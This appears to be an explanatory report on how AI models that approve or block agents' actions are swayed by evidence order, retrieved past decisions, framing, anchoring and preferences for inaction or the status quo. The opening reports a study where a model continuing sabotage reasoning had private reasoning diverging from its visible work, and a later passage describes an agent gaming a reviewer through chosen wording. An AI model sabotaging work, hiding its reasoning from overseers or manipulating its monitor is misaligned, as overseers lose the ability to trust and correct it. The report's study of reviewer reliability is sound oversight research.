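When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's private reasoning disagreed with its visible work 65% of the time, according to *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study. The rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5% to 8%. Someone who read only the agent's reports could therefore miss some of these cases.

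Companies have good reason to want consistent reviews, so one might tell its model to treat similar requests alike. If the model wrongly approved the deletion of another department's payroll folder last week, that instruction could lead it to approve similar requests, whether the earlier approval is still in the conversation or a search tool has retrieved it. Rodríguez Salgado tested only one strongly worded sentence, so the effect of a milder instruction is unknown. The company could measure the effect of its own instruction by putting a known bad approval in the record and comparing the model's decisions with and without the instruction.

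## Order and context when models approve actions or judge harm

Models already approve and block actions in widely used software. In August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, switched its default on individual and team plans from asking the user to having a model check commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's agent, Codex, uses a separate reviewing model in a similar way.

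In experiments on similar tasks, some models changed a decision when only the order of the file's contents or the label on an old case changed. Others made the opposite mistake and kept a verdict that a new rule should have reversed.

### One proposal in several orders

Bounite and Iklassov took 98 proposed actions from simulated customer-service conversations, without selecting them by outcome. They put each action in a file with the company's policy and the conversation so far. Seven models read the files and answered "allow", "block" or "ask" (which passes the decision to the user). Each model received the same contents of every file in the standard order and in six to ten random orders.

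| Judge | Proposals with more than one answer | Disagreement between two random orders | Main kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 3% | Allow/block |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 7% | Allow/block |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 26% | 8% | Allow/block |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 26% | Allow/ask |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 47% | Allow/block |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 39% | Allow/ask |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 91% | 39% | Allow/ask |

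The share of proposals with more than one answer rises with the number of orders tried. The flip rate measures disagreement between two orders and can be compared directly with the rerun baseline, which was 0% to 2.8% for the six judges other than Gemini. Order clearly changed those six judges' decisions. The evidence for Gemini is weaker because a single rerun changed its answer on 1 of the 98 proposals, which is not far below 3%. Gemini also saw fewer orders than the others, but its answers still varied least when Bounite and Iklassov compared all seven judges on the same number of orders.

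These results show that order affects decisions, but they don't show a recency effect, because Bounite and Iklassov don't report which part of the file came last when a decision changed. A model that applies the policy less reliably when the policy is far from the proposed action could produce the same figures without favouring either end of the file. Bounite and Iklassov also moved whole parts of the file, which is more like moving the news article in Zarei and colleagues' experiment than swapping the two notes about the folder.

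The proposals weren't labeled with correct answers, so the test measures only consistency. But when a model allows a proposal in one order and blocks it in another, at least one of those answers must be wrong. This puts the average error rate at 3.5% or more for Qwen3.8-27B and 4% or more for K2-Horizon. The true rates could be much higher, because the test doesn't detect errors that a model repeats in every order.

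When the three steadiest judges changed their answers on a proposal, they allowed the action in some orders and blocked it in others. They never answered "ask" on these proposals, though a company might hope that a model would pass a case to a person when it could go either way.

Order doesn't always matter this much. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026), changing which documents an agent read changed its decisions, while reordering the same documents did not. A company that checks only the order of documents could therefore miss the larger influence of which documents its search tool retrieves.

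### Past cases in the file

If the company's search tool retrieves last week's mistaken approval, the reviewing model receives both the facts of that case and the recorded decision. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the facts and the decision separately. Their cases were refund, warranty and claim requests under written policies. A mistake in such cases usually costs money rather than endangering anyone, but the decisions take the same form as safety-related approvals.

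In one case, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rental runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs when it saw no past cases. The researchers then added three past cases that were nearly identical to the request but clearly excluded by the policy, such as one in which the guests had left the tap running for an hour. The model never approved the refund when all three were marked "deny", and approved it every time when the same three were marked "approve".

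The table shows the average percentage-point change in approval across 65 close calls. To measure the effect of the facts, the researchers removed the recorded decisions and replaced past cases that the policy clearly excluded with cases it clearly covered.

| Model | Recorded decisions change from "deny" to "approve" | Facts change from clear denials to clear approvals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
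| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |

Four models followed the recorded decisions. For Opus, Terra and Sol, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The facts of the cases had the opposite effect on every model, making a request look weaker beside strong cases and stronger beside weak ones. If the company's search tool retrieved three obviously safe deletions, deleting the payroll folder might look more dangerous than it would alone.

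This resembles the contrast effect in Temkit's runs of verdicts, but Yao and colleagues offer a second explanation. A model may infer from the strong cases what the current request lacks, even if the policy doesn't require it. The effect was about 25 points both for requests that human annotators would approve and for those they would deny, so comparing the two groups doesn't favour either explanation.

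Warnings only partly reduced the effect of recorded past decisions on DeepSeek. The effect fell from 39 points to 22 when the instructions explained that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence, and to 29 when they said not to rely on past decisions at all. It was much smaller, and no longer clearly different from zero, when the past cases were near-copies of a request other than the one under review. But search tools are built to find similar cases, and when a keyword search chose the past cases, reversing every recorded decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate 25 points toward the reversed decisions.

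Accurate records can also make a model's decisions worse. On requests where annotators had agreed on an answer, showing retrieved cases with correct decisions lowered Opus's agreement with the annotators by 20 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 15, compared with showing no cases. Without retrieved cases, Sol matched the annotators 95% of the time. The researchers selected these close calls because DeepSeek was inconsistent on them, so the drop should be smaller on routine requests.

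Something similar happens in a deployed reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the reviewing model wrongly approves a command, it has usually recognised the danger but read too much into earlier consent, such as the user's approval of one similar action. Adding the agent's own messages and the results of its commands to the input made the reviewer worse at catching such actions, so Anthropic leaves them out. These additions changed both the length and the content of the input, and either could explain the result.

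A misleading note can influence a judge even when the judge checks the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also read a false assessment from an earlier screening scored the transfer 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. This is a single example, but the failure was a false alarm, because the judge had already found the evidence that cleared the transfer.

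### When the rules change and the verdict doesn't

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found the opposite fault in 13 models that classified users' requests as safe or unsafe. They first tested whether the judges used explanations of unfamiliar words and events. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 70% of verdicts stayed the same when an explanation was added. This may not show rigidity, because the explanations didn't change the correct answers and the judges probably knew most of the terms already. On English requests involving slang and events from after July 2024, explanations changed about twice as many verdicts and improved accuracy somewhat. Irrelevant explanations did little damage.

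The stronger evidence that the judges are rigid comes from changing the safety policy. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. The new policies should have reversed more than 15% of the verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy hardly affected their accuracy under the original rules, which suggests that they were applying a standard learned in training.

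The judges could follow the new rules better than this. When the researchers kept the same definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges made more than twice as many of the expected changes. Most also did well under an absurd policy that made only ball sports unsafe. Exceptions included the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which gave the wrong answer 15% to 45% of the time on harmful requests, which the sports policy permitted.

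A developer may want a safety judge to resist an instruction to call harmful requests safe. It is harder to defend a judge that resists a stricter policy, because it then approves material that the company has decided to block. The judges in this study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may follow custom policies better.

Rigidity and sensitivity to order can both result from how strongly a model favors one answer over the other. Training makes a model strongly favor one verdict on obviously harmful requests, so a small position bias can't reverse it, and often a new policy can't either. When the answer is less clear, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund, an old label or a change of order can decide it.

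A low flip rate can be misleading, because a judge that ignores the policy will give the same verdict wherever the policy appears in the file. To rule this out, a tester could change a fact or rule that ought to reverse the verdict and count how often the verdict changes.

### Choosing whether to look at the evidence

Those tests supply the model's evidence, but a reviewer that can look up more may choose not to. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests whether four models inspect safety evidence before launching an AI system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The test, SAFE, has 900 scenarios. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. Inspection deducts between 0 and 60 points, except in some scenarios where it triggers a review that could cancel the project.

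When offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Inspection rates depended heavily on the possible harm. o3 inspected 15% of the time when the worst likely finding was a documentation error, and 89% when it was bias against a protected group. In 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when doing so used no points and carried no obligations. When inspecting used 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus and to between 18% and 33% for the others.

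Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 points in the three models that didn't already inspect almost everything. Tafveez treats this as a weak response, given how often the models explained their choices in terms of expected value. A rough calculation makes it less surprising. If an undetected problem always causes a failure, then inspecting and cancelling saves 150 points whenever there is a problem:

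> Net value of inspecting = 150 × probability of a problem − cost of inspecting

Inspection is worth 15 points before subtracting its cost when the probability is 10%, and 105 points when it is 70%. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% therefore changes the best choice when inspection costs 30 or 60 points, but not when it costs 0 or 10. If only the two more serious kinds of problem cause failures, an agent that always made the best choice would inspect 25 percentage points more often across those four costs. The models' increases were not far below that. SAFE doesn't specify how often a problem leads to a failure, so it can't show that the models gave probability too little weight.

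The way the prompt described the evidence also affected some choices. One version mentioned only background records that might contain something relevant, while another mentioned a named report that might be in the records. Tafveez calls this framing, but it differs from the framing effect, which concerns gains and losses. The decision whether to inspect stayed the same in 74% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model and the versions compared. Tafveez then selected 25 borderline cases per model in which the model had skipped the vaguely described records, and described the evidence as a report instead. The models chose to inspect in 48% to 80% of these cases.

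Those high rates don't describe typical scenarios, because Tafveez chose cases where the wording had already seemed to matter. The wording also slightly changed what the model could expect to find. Even so, the explanations were a poor guide to the cause, since only 20% to 68% of them mentioned the report framing. Sonnet showed the opposite mismatch when Tafveez raised the stated chance of a problem. More than 90% of its explanations mentioned the increase, but only 30% of its decisions changed.

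Tafveez also argues that seeking evidence and acting cautiously on it are separate traits, partly because Opus inspected most often but halted the smallest share of the launches it inspected, 53%. But half of the scenarios contained problems serious enough to require a halt, so a perfect reviewer that inspected everything would halt about 50%. Opus halted every launch it inspected that had such a problem. Its overall rate was low mostly because it inspected many harmless launches, so the rate is not a sign of recklessness.

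### What a flipped decision costs

Wrongly approving an action and wrongly blocking one rarely do equal harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to stopping a harmless action, 5 to approving an action that needed a person's consent, and 50 to approving a catastrophic one. Under these assumed penalties, the best policy for a set of 125 mostly difficult actions was to send almost all of them to a person.

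The same costs apply to the earlier hypothetical test of 100 proposals, in which the model blocked 12 actions only when the warning came last and 3 only when it came first. Suppose those 3 were harmless. The table gives the total cost of the errors on these 15 actions.

| Dangerous actions among the 12 | Warning last | Reassurance last, each wrong approval costs 5 | Reassurance last, each wrong approval costs 50 |
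|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 53 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 153 |

With one dangerous action among the 12, putting the reassurance last leads to a slightly smaller loss if a wrong approval counts as a loss of 5, but almost five times the loss if it counts as 50. In general, blocking has the lower expected loss when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + r), where r is the loss from a wrong approval divided by the loss from a wrong block. That threshold is about 17% when r is 5 and 2% when r is 50.

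Putting the warning last is a poor way to make a reviewer model cautious, because it changes only the decisions that are sensitive to order. A lower threshold for blocking would instead apply to every action, based on its estimated danger.

Anthropic has published error rates for its two-stage reviewer. The first stage, a fast filter, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. In the second stage, the model reasons again about every action the filter flagged. With both stages, the system blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of dangerous ones.

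| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions approved | Total cost if a wrong approval costs 50 | Total cost if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 842 | 6.6 | 1,172 | 1,502 |
| Filter and reasoning | 40 | 17 | 890 | 1,740 |

The full system is the better choice until a wrong approval is about 77 times as bad as a wrong block. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, it would remain the better choice up to a ratio of nearly 800. The miss rate is uncertain because Anthropic measured it on only 52 dangerous actions. The full system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

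A wrong block does little harm in Claude Code because the agent usually finds another way after one retry. It can do more harm elsewhere, such as when a moderator blocks a question about resources on self-harm, which may keep someone from getting help. A reviewer that stops an administrator from disconnecting an intruder may allow the harm it was meant to prevent.

Answering "ask" isn't always a safe compromise either. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one ordinary permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate did not fall. If the person asked behaves like these testers, changing "block" to "ask" on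 a dangerous action is nearly the same as approving it. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people who had more to lose or saw fewer requests might read each one more carefully.

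## Anchoring, framing and the preference for inaction

A reviewing model can also change its verdict even when the order of the evidence doesn't change. Anchoring on an irrelevant number in the request could raise or lower its estimate of the danger. A framing effect might make it more willing to delete the payroll folder after reading "90% chance that nothing breaks" than after reading "10% chance that something breaks". It may also prefer whichever option involves doing nothing.

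Most experiments on these biases use business, medical or moral problems, not requests to approve an action. Many count how often models err in the same way as people. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), for example, reports that 45 models behaved in line with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. A count like this can miss a model that an irrelevant detail pushes in the opposite direction, even though that model would be no more reliable as a reviewer.

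### Six biases on one scale

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measured the direction of each shift as well as its size. The experiment used 30 short scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases, from a set of 30,000 tests introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). Each scenario had a plain version and a version with a change that should not matter, such as an added number. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times, choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options. Some models were also run with different limits on their reasoning, for a total of 12,350 calls.

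The score for each scenario is

> s = k × (average option with the change − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

Here k is +1 if the bias would move people to a higher option and −1 if it would move them to a lower one. Suppose a model's average rating for the danger of deleting the folder is option 4 on an 11-option scale. When a line is added to the request saying it is number 95 in the queue, the average rises to 5.5. A high anchor raises people's estimates, so k is +1 and the score is 1.5/10 = +0.15. If the average had fallen to 2.5 instead, the score would be −0.15, which is a distortion of the same size but in the opposite direction to the human bias.

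| Bias | Usual pattern in people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Choices change when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
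| Escalation of commitment | People keep investing in a failing course that they chose earlier | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | Events that come easily to mind seem more likely | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Only anchoring matched the human direction, and it did in all seven models. Framing reliably had the opposite effect to the one seen in humans. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were also opposite to the human pattern in every model, but none of the three was statistically significant after correction for testing six biases. Kraishan classes availability bias as absent because its score was small and one model had the opposite sign from the rest.

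Five scenarios per bias is a small sample. All seven models were given the same five, so an oddity in the wording could have pushed them all in the same direction, though Kraishan argues that the choice of scenarios alone would not have done this. Malberg and colleagues, who tested 20 earlier models on the full benchmark, reported biases in the same direction as those of humans. The difference could be due to newer training methods or to the small sample of scenarios.

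The loss aversion score, the largest in the table, has a further problem. Kraishan's scoring counts any shift between the two versions of a scenario as a bias, which assumes that the versions differ only in something irrelevant. But Kraishan also suggests that the models answer these scenarios as someone maximising the average payoff would. If that person would answer the two versions differently, the difference between the versions is relevant, and the score may reflect correct arithmetic rather than bias.

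### An irrelevant number

The anchoring scores ranged from +0.11 for Qwen3's reasoning version to +0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. The average of +0.163 is a shift of about 16 points on an 11-option scale from 0 to 100. If a ticket number or file size had that strong an anchoring effect, it could raise a danger rating of 40 above a blocking threshold of 50.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, compared a model called Jev with people on a sentencing task. Jev returns choices, scores and probabilities for other software to use and doesn't write text, which makes it closer to an automated reviewer than a chatbot is. In the original experiment, experienced legal professionals rolled dice before proposing a prison sentence. The average sentence was 5.28 months after a total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9. Jev read a line giving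 the total of two dice and then a shoplifting case, and its average sentence rose from 6.25 months to 6.55.

That shift is about an eighth of the human shift, but it doesn't show that Jev resists anchors better than people do. Jev had to answer on a scale from 3 to 9 months, and it spread its probabilities so widely that the average stayed near the middle. Its average confidence never exceeded 17.6%. People who roll the dice themselves may also pay more attention to the total than a model that reads it in passing.

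### Gains and losses

Psychologists use "framing effect" for two findings in which negative wording can have opposite effects on risk-taking. When people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, they tend to take the sure outcome if the options are described as gains and to gamble if they are described as losses. When people judge a single option, they like it less if they read its failure rate rather than its success rate, which makes them more cautious.

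The single-option kind is closer to a request for approval. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 240 decisions in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and consumer law. Each scenario described someone considering a choice such as a treatment or an investment. The gain version gave the chance of a good outcome ("60% chance of a favorable outcome"), and the loss version gave the chance of missing it (40%). Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". These answers correspond to approve, block and ask, although the decisions were personal and no software agent was involved.

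The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also tested three of the models with more conversational prompts. In those models, answers to the two wordings differed 34.3% of the time, while reruns of the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, so most of the changes were due to the wording.

Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Loss wording therefore made the model more cautious in at least 92% of the cases where its answer changed, and a company that counted only switches between approving and blocking would have missed nearly all of this shift.

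| Model | Answers that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

The models also rated the risk of each step from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. Anchoring may contribute to this difference, because the loss version contains the larger number in the first case ("80% chance of not succeeding") and the smaller number in the second. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the number's size from the effect of the wording.

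Whoever writes a request can exploit this kind of framing. If an agent describes its own proposed actions and its training rewards it for getting them approved, it could learn to truthfully state the chance of success and leave the reviewer to work out the chance of failure.

The benchmark doesn't show which wording leads to better advice, because most of the scenarios have no agreed correct answer. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

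These results seem to conflict with Kraishan's, but the two studies may have measured different framing effects. Loss wording moved Zhang and colleagues' models the way it moves people who judge a single option, whereas Kraishan describes the human framing effect as a change in willingness to take risks. If Kraishan's five framing scenarios were choices about risk, a model that treats loss wording as a warning would shift in the opposite direction from people in that study, even though it would match them in Zhang and colleagues'.

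### Familiar problems and edited ones

Many tests of bias reuse famous problems that appear with their answers in textbooks and on websites, so a model may have learned the answers without learning to avoid the errors. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore gave Jev both the original problems and edited versions with the same structure.

In one famous problem, people read a description of a woman and judge whether she is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because it is true only when the first is. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times, with average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answer.

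The effect of framing also changed direction between versions. Jev chose between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average result. Loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 points in the original problem, as it would in people, but lowered it by 11 points in the edited problem. Neither effect was visible in its final choices, because it took the sure outcome in all but 15 of 2,000 answers.

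People tend to continue a project because they have already put money into it, and Jev showed a small effect in the same direction. In all 2,000 answers, Jev refused to invest further, but earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original problem, and from 0% to about 9% in the edited one. This is weak evidence against the idea that language models generally reverse the human tendency, although Jev's design differs from that of Kraishan's chat models.

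The test closest to a safety decision measured zero-risk bias, the common preference for eliminating one small risk completely even when another option would prevent more harm. In the edited version, Jev chose between two equally expensive programmes, one that eliminated a small risk and one that prevented more harm. It chose the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that programme was listed second, but only 65.6% of the time when it was listed first. Jev's apparent bias towards zero risk therefore depended on the order of the options.

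### Ten errors in medical reasoning

Medicine allows a comparison between models and professionals who make high-stakes decisions. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), Wang and Redelmeier tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases. They wrote two versions of a short case for each bias, with the same clinical facts in both, and had the models answer as 500 imaginary clinicians with different specialties and levels of experience.

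Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases tested. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival figures, but in 12% when the case gave the equivalent mortality figures. This gap of 63 percentage points was larger than the 34-point gap among physicians in earlier research on a similar case.

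One of the ten tests changed only the order of the evidence. When the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, GPT-4 always listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, among the possible diagnoses. When it opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease, GPT-4 listed embolism only 26% of the time. This is a large primacy effect, whereas the family physicians in Bergus and colleagues' experiment showed recency. But the physicians were estimating a probability rather than listing possible causes, and the first symptom may determine which causes a model considers.

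GPT-4's ratings of decisions also depended on how they turned out. It rated a treatment inappropriate in 85% of its answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. A model with this bias, if used to audit past approvals, would fault reasonable ones that turned out badly and pass reckless ones that did no damage.

The exception was base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a positive test. GPT-4 did much better than doctors do on such problems, correctly calculating the probability of disease in 94% of answers when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare.

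These figures are less firm than the sample size implies, because all 500 simulated clinicians were the same model reading the same case. They show how consistently the model answered that case, not how it would answer others. Gemini did not show the framing effect in the surgery case, and on some other biases it moved in the opposite direction from people. Both models are also long out of date. RSNA News' *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports more recent evidence of the general problem, from a study of how biased prompts affect models' accuracy on radiology exam questions. Those questions have known answers, so a change in accuracy is easier to interpret than a change in advice.

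### Whether more reasoning helps

Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower thinking can correct. If written reasoning works like slow thinking, it should reduce these biases in models. Kraishan tested this by comparing reasoning models with versions that answered directly, and by varying how much the models could write before answering.

Across the four families, the reasoning versions were slightly more biased, by an average of 0.031. For comparison, most models' shifts averaged between 0.24 and 0.30 in size. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157), but the 95% interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so if reasoning reduces bias on these scenarios, the reduction is probably small.

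The evidence on longer reasoning is weaker, because the limits often did not change how much the models wrote. The table gives the average reasoning length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

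GPT-5.1 wrote the same short passage regardless of the token limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually produced, and found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. Anchoring was as strong with the longest reasoning as with none, although an instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt seemed to lower it slightly. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so the experiment gives no evidence about much longer reasoning.

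### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

Larger models may make better estimates without making more rational choices. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 questions from classic experiments on people. Ten were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and six were about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. Each model answered every question 100 times.

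In one of the preference questions, the model is first told to imagine receiving $1,000 and to choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. It is then told to imagine receiving $2,000 and to choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both sure options leave it with $1,500, and both gambles leave it with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first choice but gamble in the second.

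| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models generally gave fewer human-like answers to preference questions and fewer rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave rational answers to only two belief questions. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes larger models' preferences more like people's, and that more data and computing power improve their statistical reasoning. They did not test either explanation.

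GPT-4's medical results fit this division, since it handled base rates well but was highly sensitive to whether outcomes were worded as survival or mortality. A reviewing model must both estimate how likely a deletion is to cause damage, which is a belief, and decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a preference unless the company sets a rule. Upgrading to a larger model could improve the estimate and still make the decision more sensitive to wording.

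Bini and colleagues count anchoring among the belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that question rationally, yet all seven of Kraishan's newer models anchored. Familiarity with the questions could explain the difference, because Bini and colleagues used the original questions and Kraishan used newly written scenarios. All 12 of Bini and colleagues' models are also several generations old, and six questions are too few to establish a trend in preferences.

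*The Bias is in the Details* found that larger models showed up to 39.5% less bias. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bini and colleagues' result, because the overall rate of bias can fall while some biases grow.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

People often judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* combined 21 samples and found a large average effect of 0.80 standard deviations, though individual results were mixed.

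*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample on 13 moral dilemmas. The dilemmas included whether to report wrongdoing at work and whether to allow assisted suicide. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

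The models did not always favor inaction. In nine further problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, they chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

The models also tended to answer "no". This bias is separate from the preference for inaction, but a simple test may not distinguish them, because answering "no" to "Should I act?" means doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues therefore reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and compared the models with another 474 people. The models still showed both biases, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The models also showed both biases on everyday dilemmas from an online advice forum, where people showed neither.

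The two biases can have opposite effects on a reviewer's decisions. A model that leans towards "no" will block too many actions if the company asks, "Should the agent delete this folder?", but will let too many through if the company asks, "Should we block this deletion?"

Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases in Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, but the version without that tuning and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. This is good evidence that chatbot tuning created the biases in this model, but other developers tune their models differently.

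Newer models no longer share a simple leaning towards answering "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas with 1.35 million trials. It asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. The yes–no score is how often the model favoured a course of action when that required answering "yes", minus how often it did so when that required "no". A consistent model scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

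Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first in the list of answers. Huang swapped the order and attributed −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position as the last option. Putting "no" first would cut the bias to −0.49, because the preference for the last option would then favour "yes".

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, so it would pass this test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the neutral labels A and B, and balanced their order and meaning, the model scored +0.42, which means it affirmed the question far more often than it should have. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. In the yes–no version, a bias against the word "yes" had presumably cancelled out this tendency. A company that switched its reviewer from yes–no answers to lettered options could introduce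 a bias that its earlier tests did not detect.

Like the effect of position on closely matched options, these biases mattered most when the model had no strong view of the dilemma.

Reasoning helped more here than in Kraishan's experiment. It moved Sonnet 4.5's yes–no score from −0.91 to about −0.21 and lowered Luna's tendency to affirm from +0.42 to +0.22. Longer reasoning also nearly removed the effect of option order in Li and colleagues' tests. Reasoning may correct biases in how a model gives its answer more than biases in how it reads the case, though the studies used different models and tasks.

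### Favouring what is already in place

Status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements, can look like a preference for inaction. University of Waterloo researchers tested 11 models on more than 7,500 questions about vehicles, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy, using nearly 55,000 prompts in total. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered "yes" 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new (University of Waterloo, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026).

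A tendency to answer "no" can't explain that gap, because the models had to answer "yes" to support either kind of plan. Agreement with the user might explain part of it, since an existing plan is often the user's own choice. Some of the gap may also be reasonable, because a plan that is already running has usually passed some scrutiny, and abandoning it has downsides that rejecting a new plan does not. Support for an existing plan is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what such reasons justify.

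The advice on cars is a clearer sign that the models lag behind events. They recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where sales are very high, than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. Old training data could cause this lag even if the models had no preference for the status quo.

Approving an agent's actions is quite different from judging climate policy, but both involve comparing established practices with new proposals. A model reviewer with the same bias toward the status quo might approve a risky clean-up job because it has run every week for years, and reject a new rule that would exclude the payroll folder from the job.

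## How a model's architecture and training make position matter

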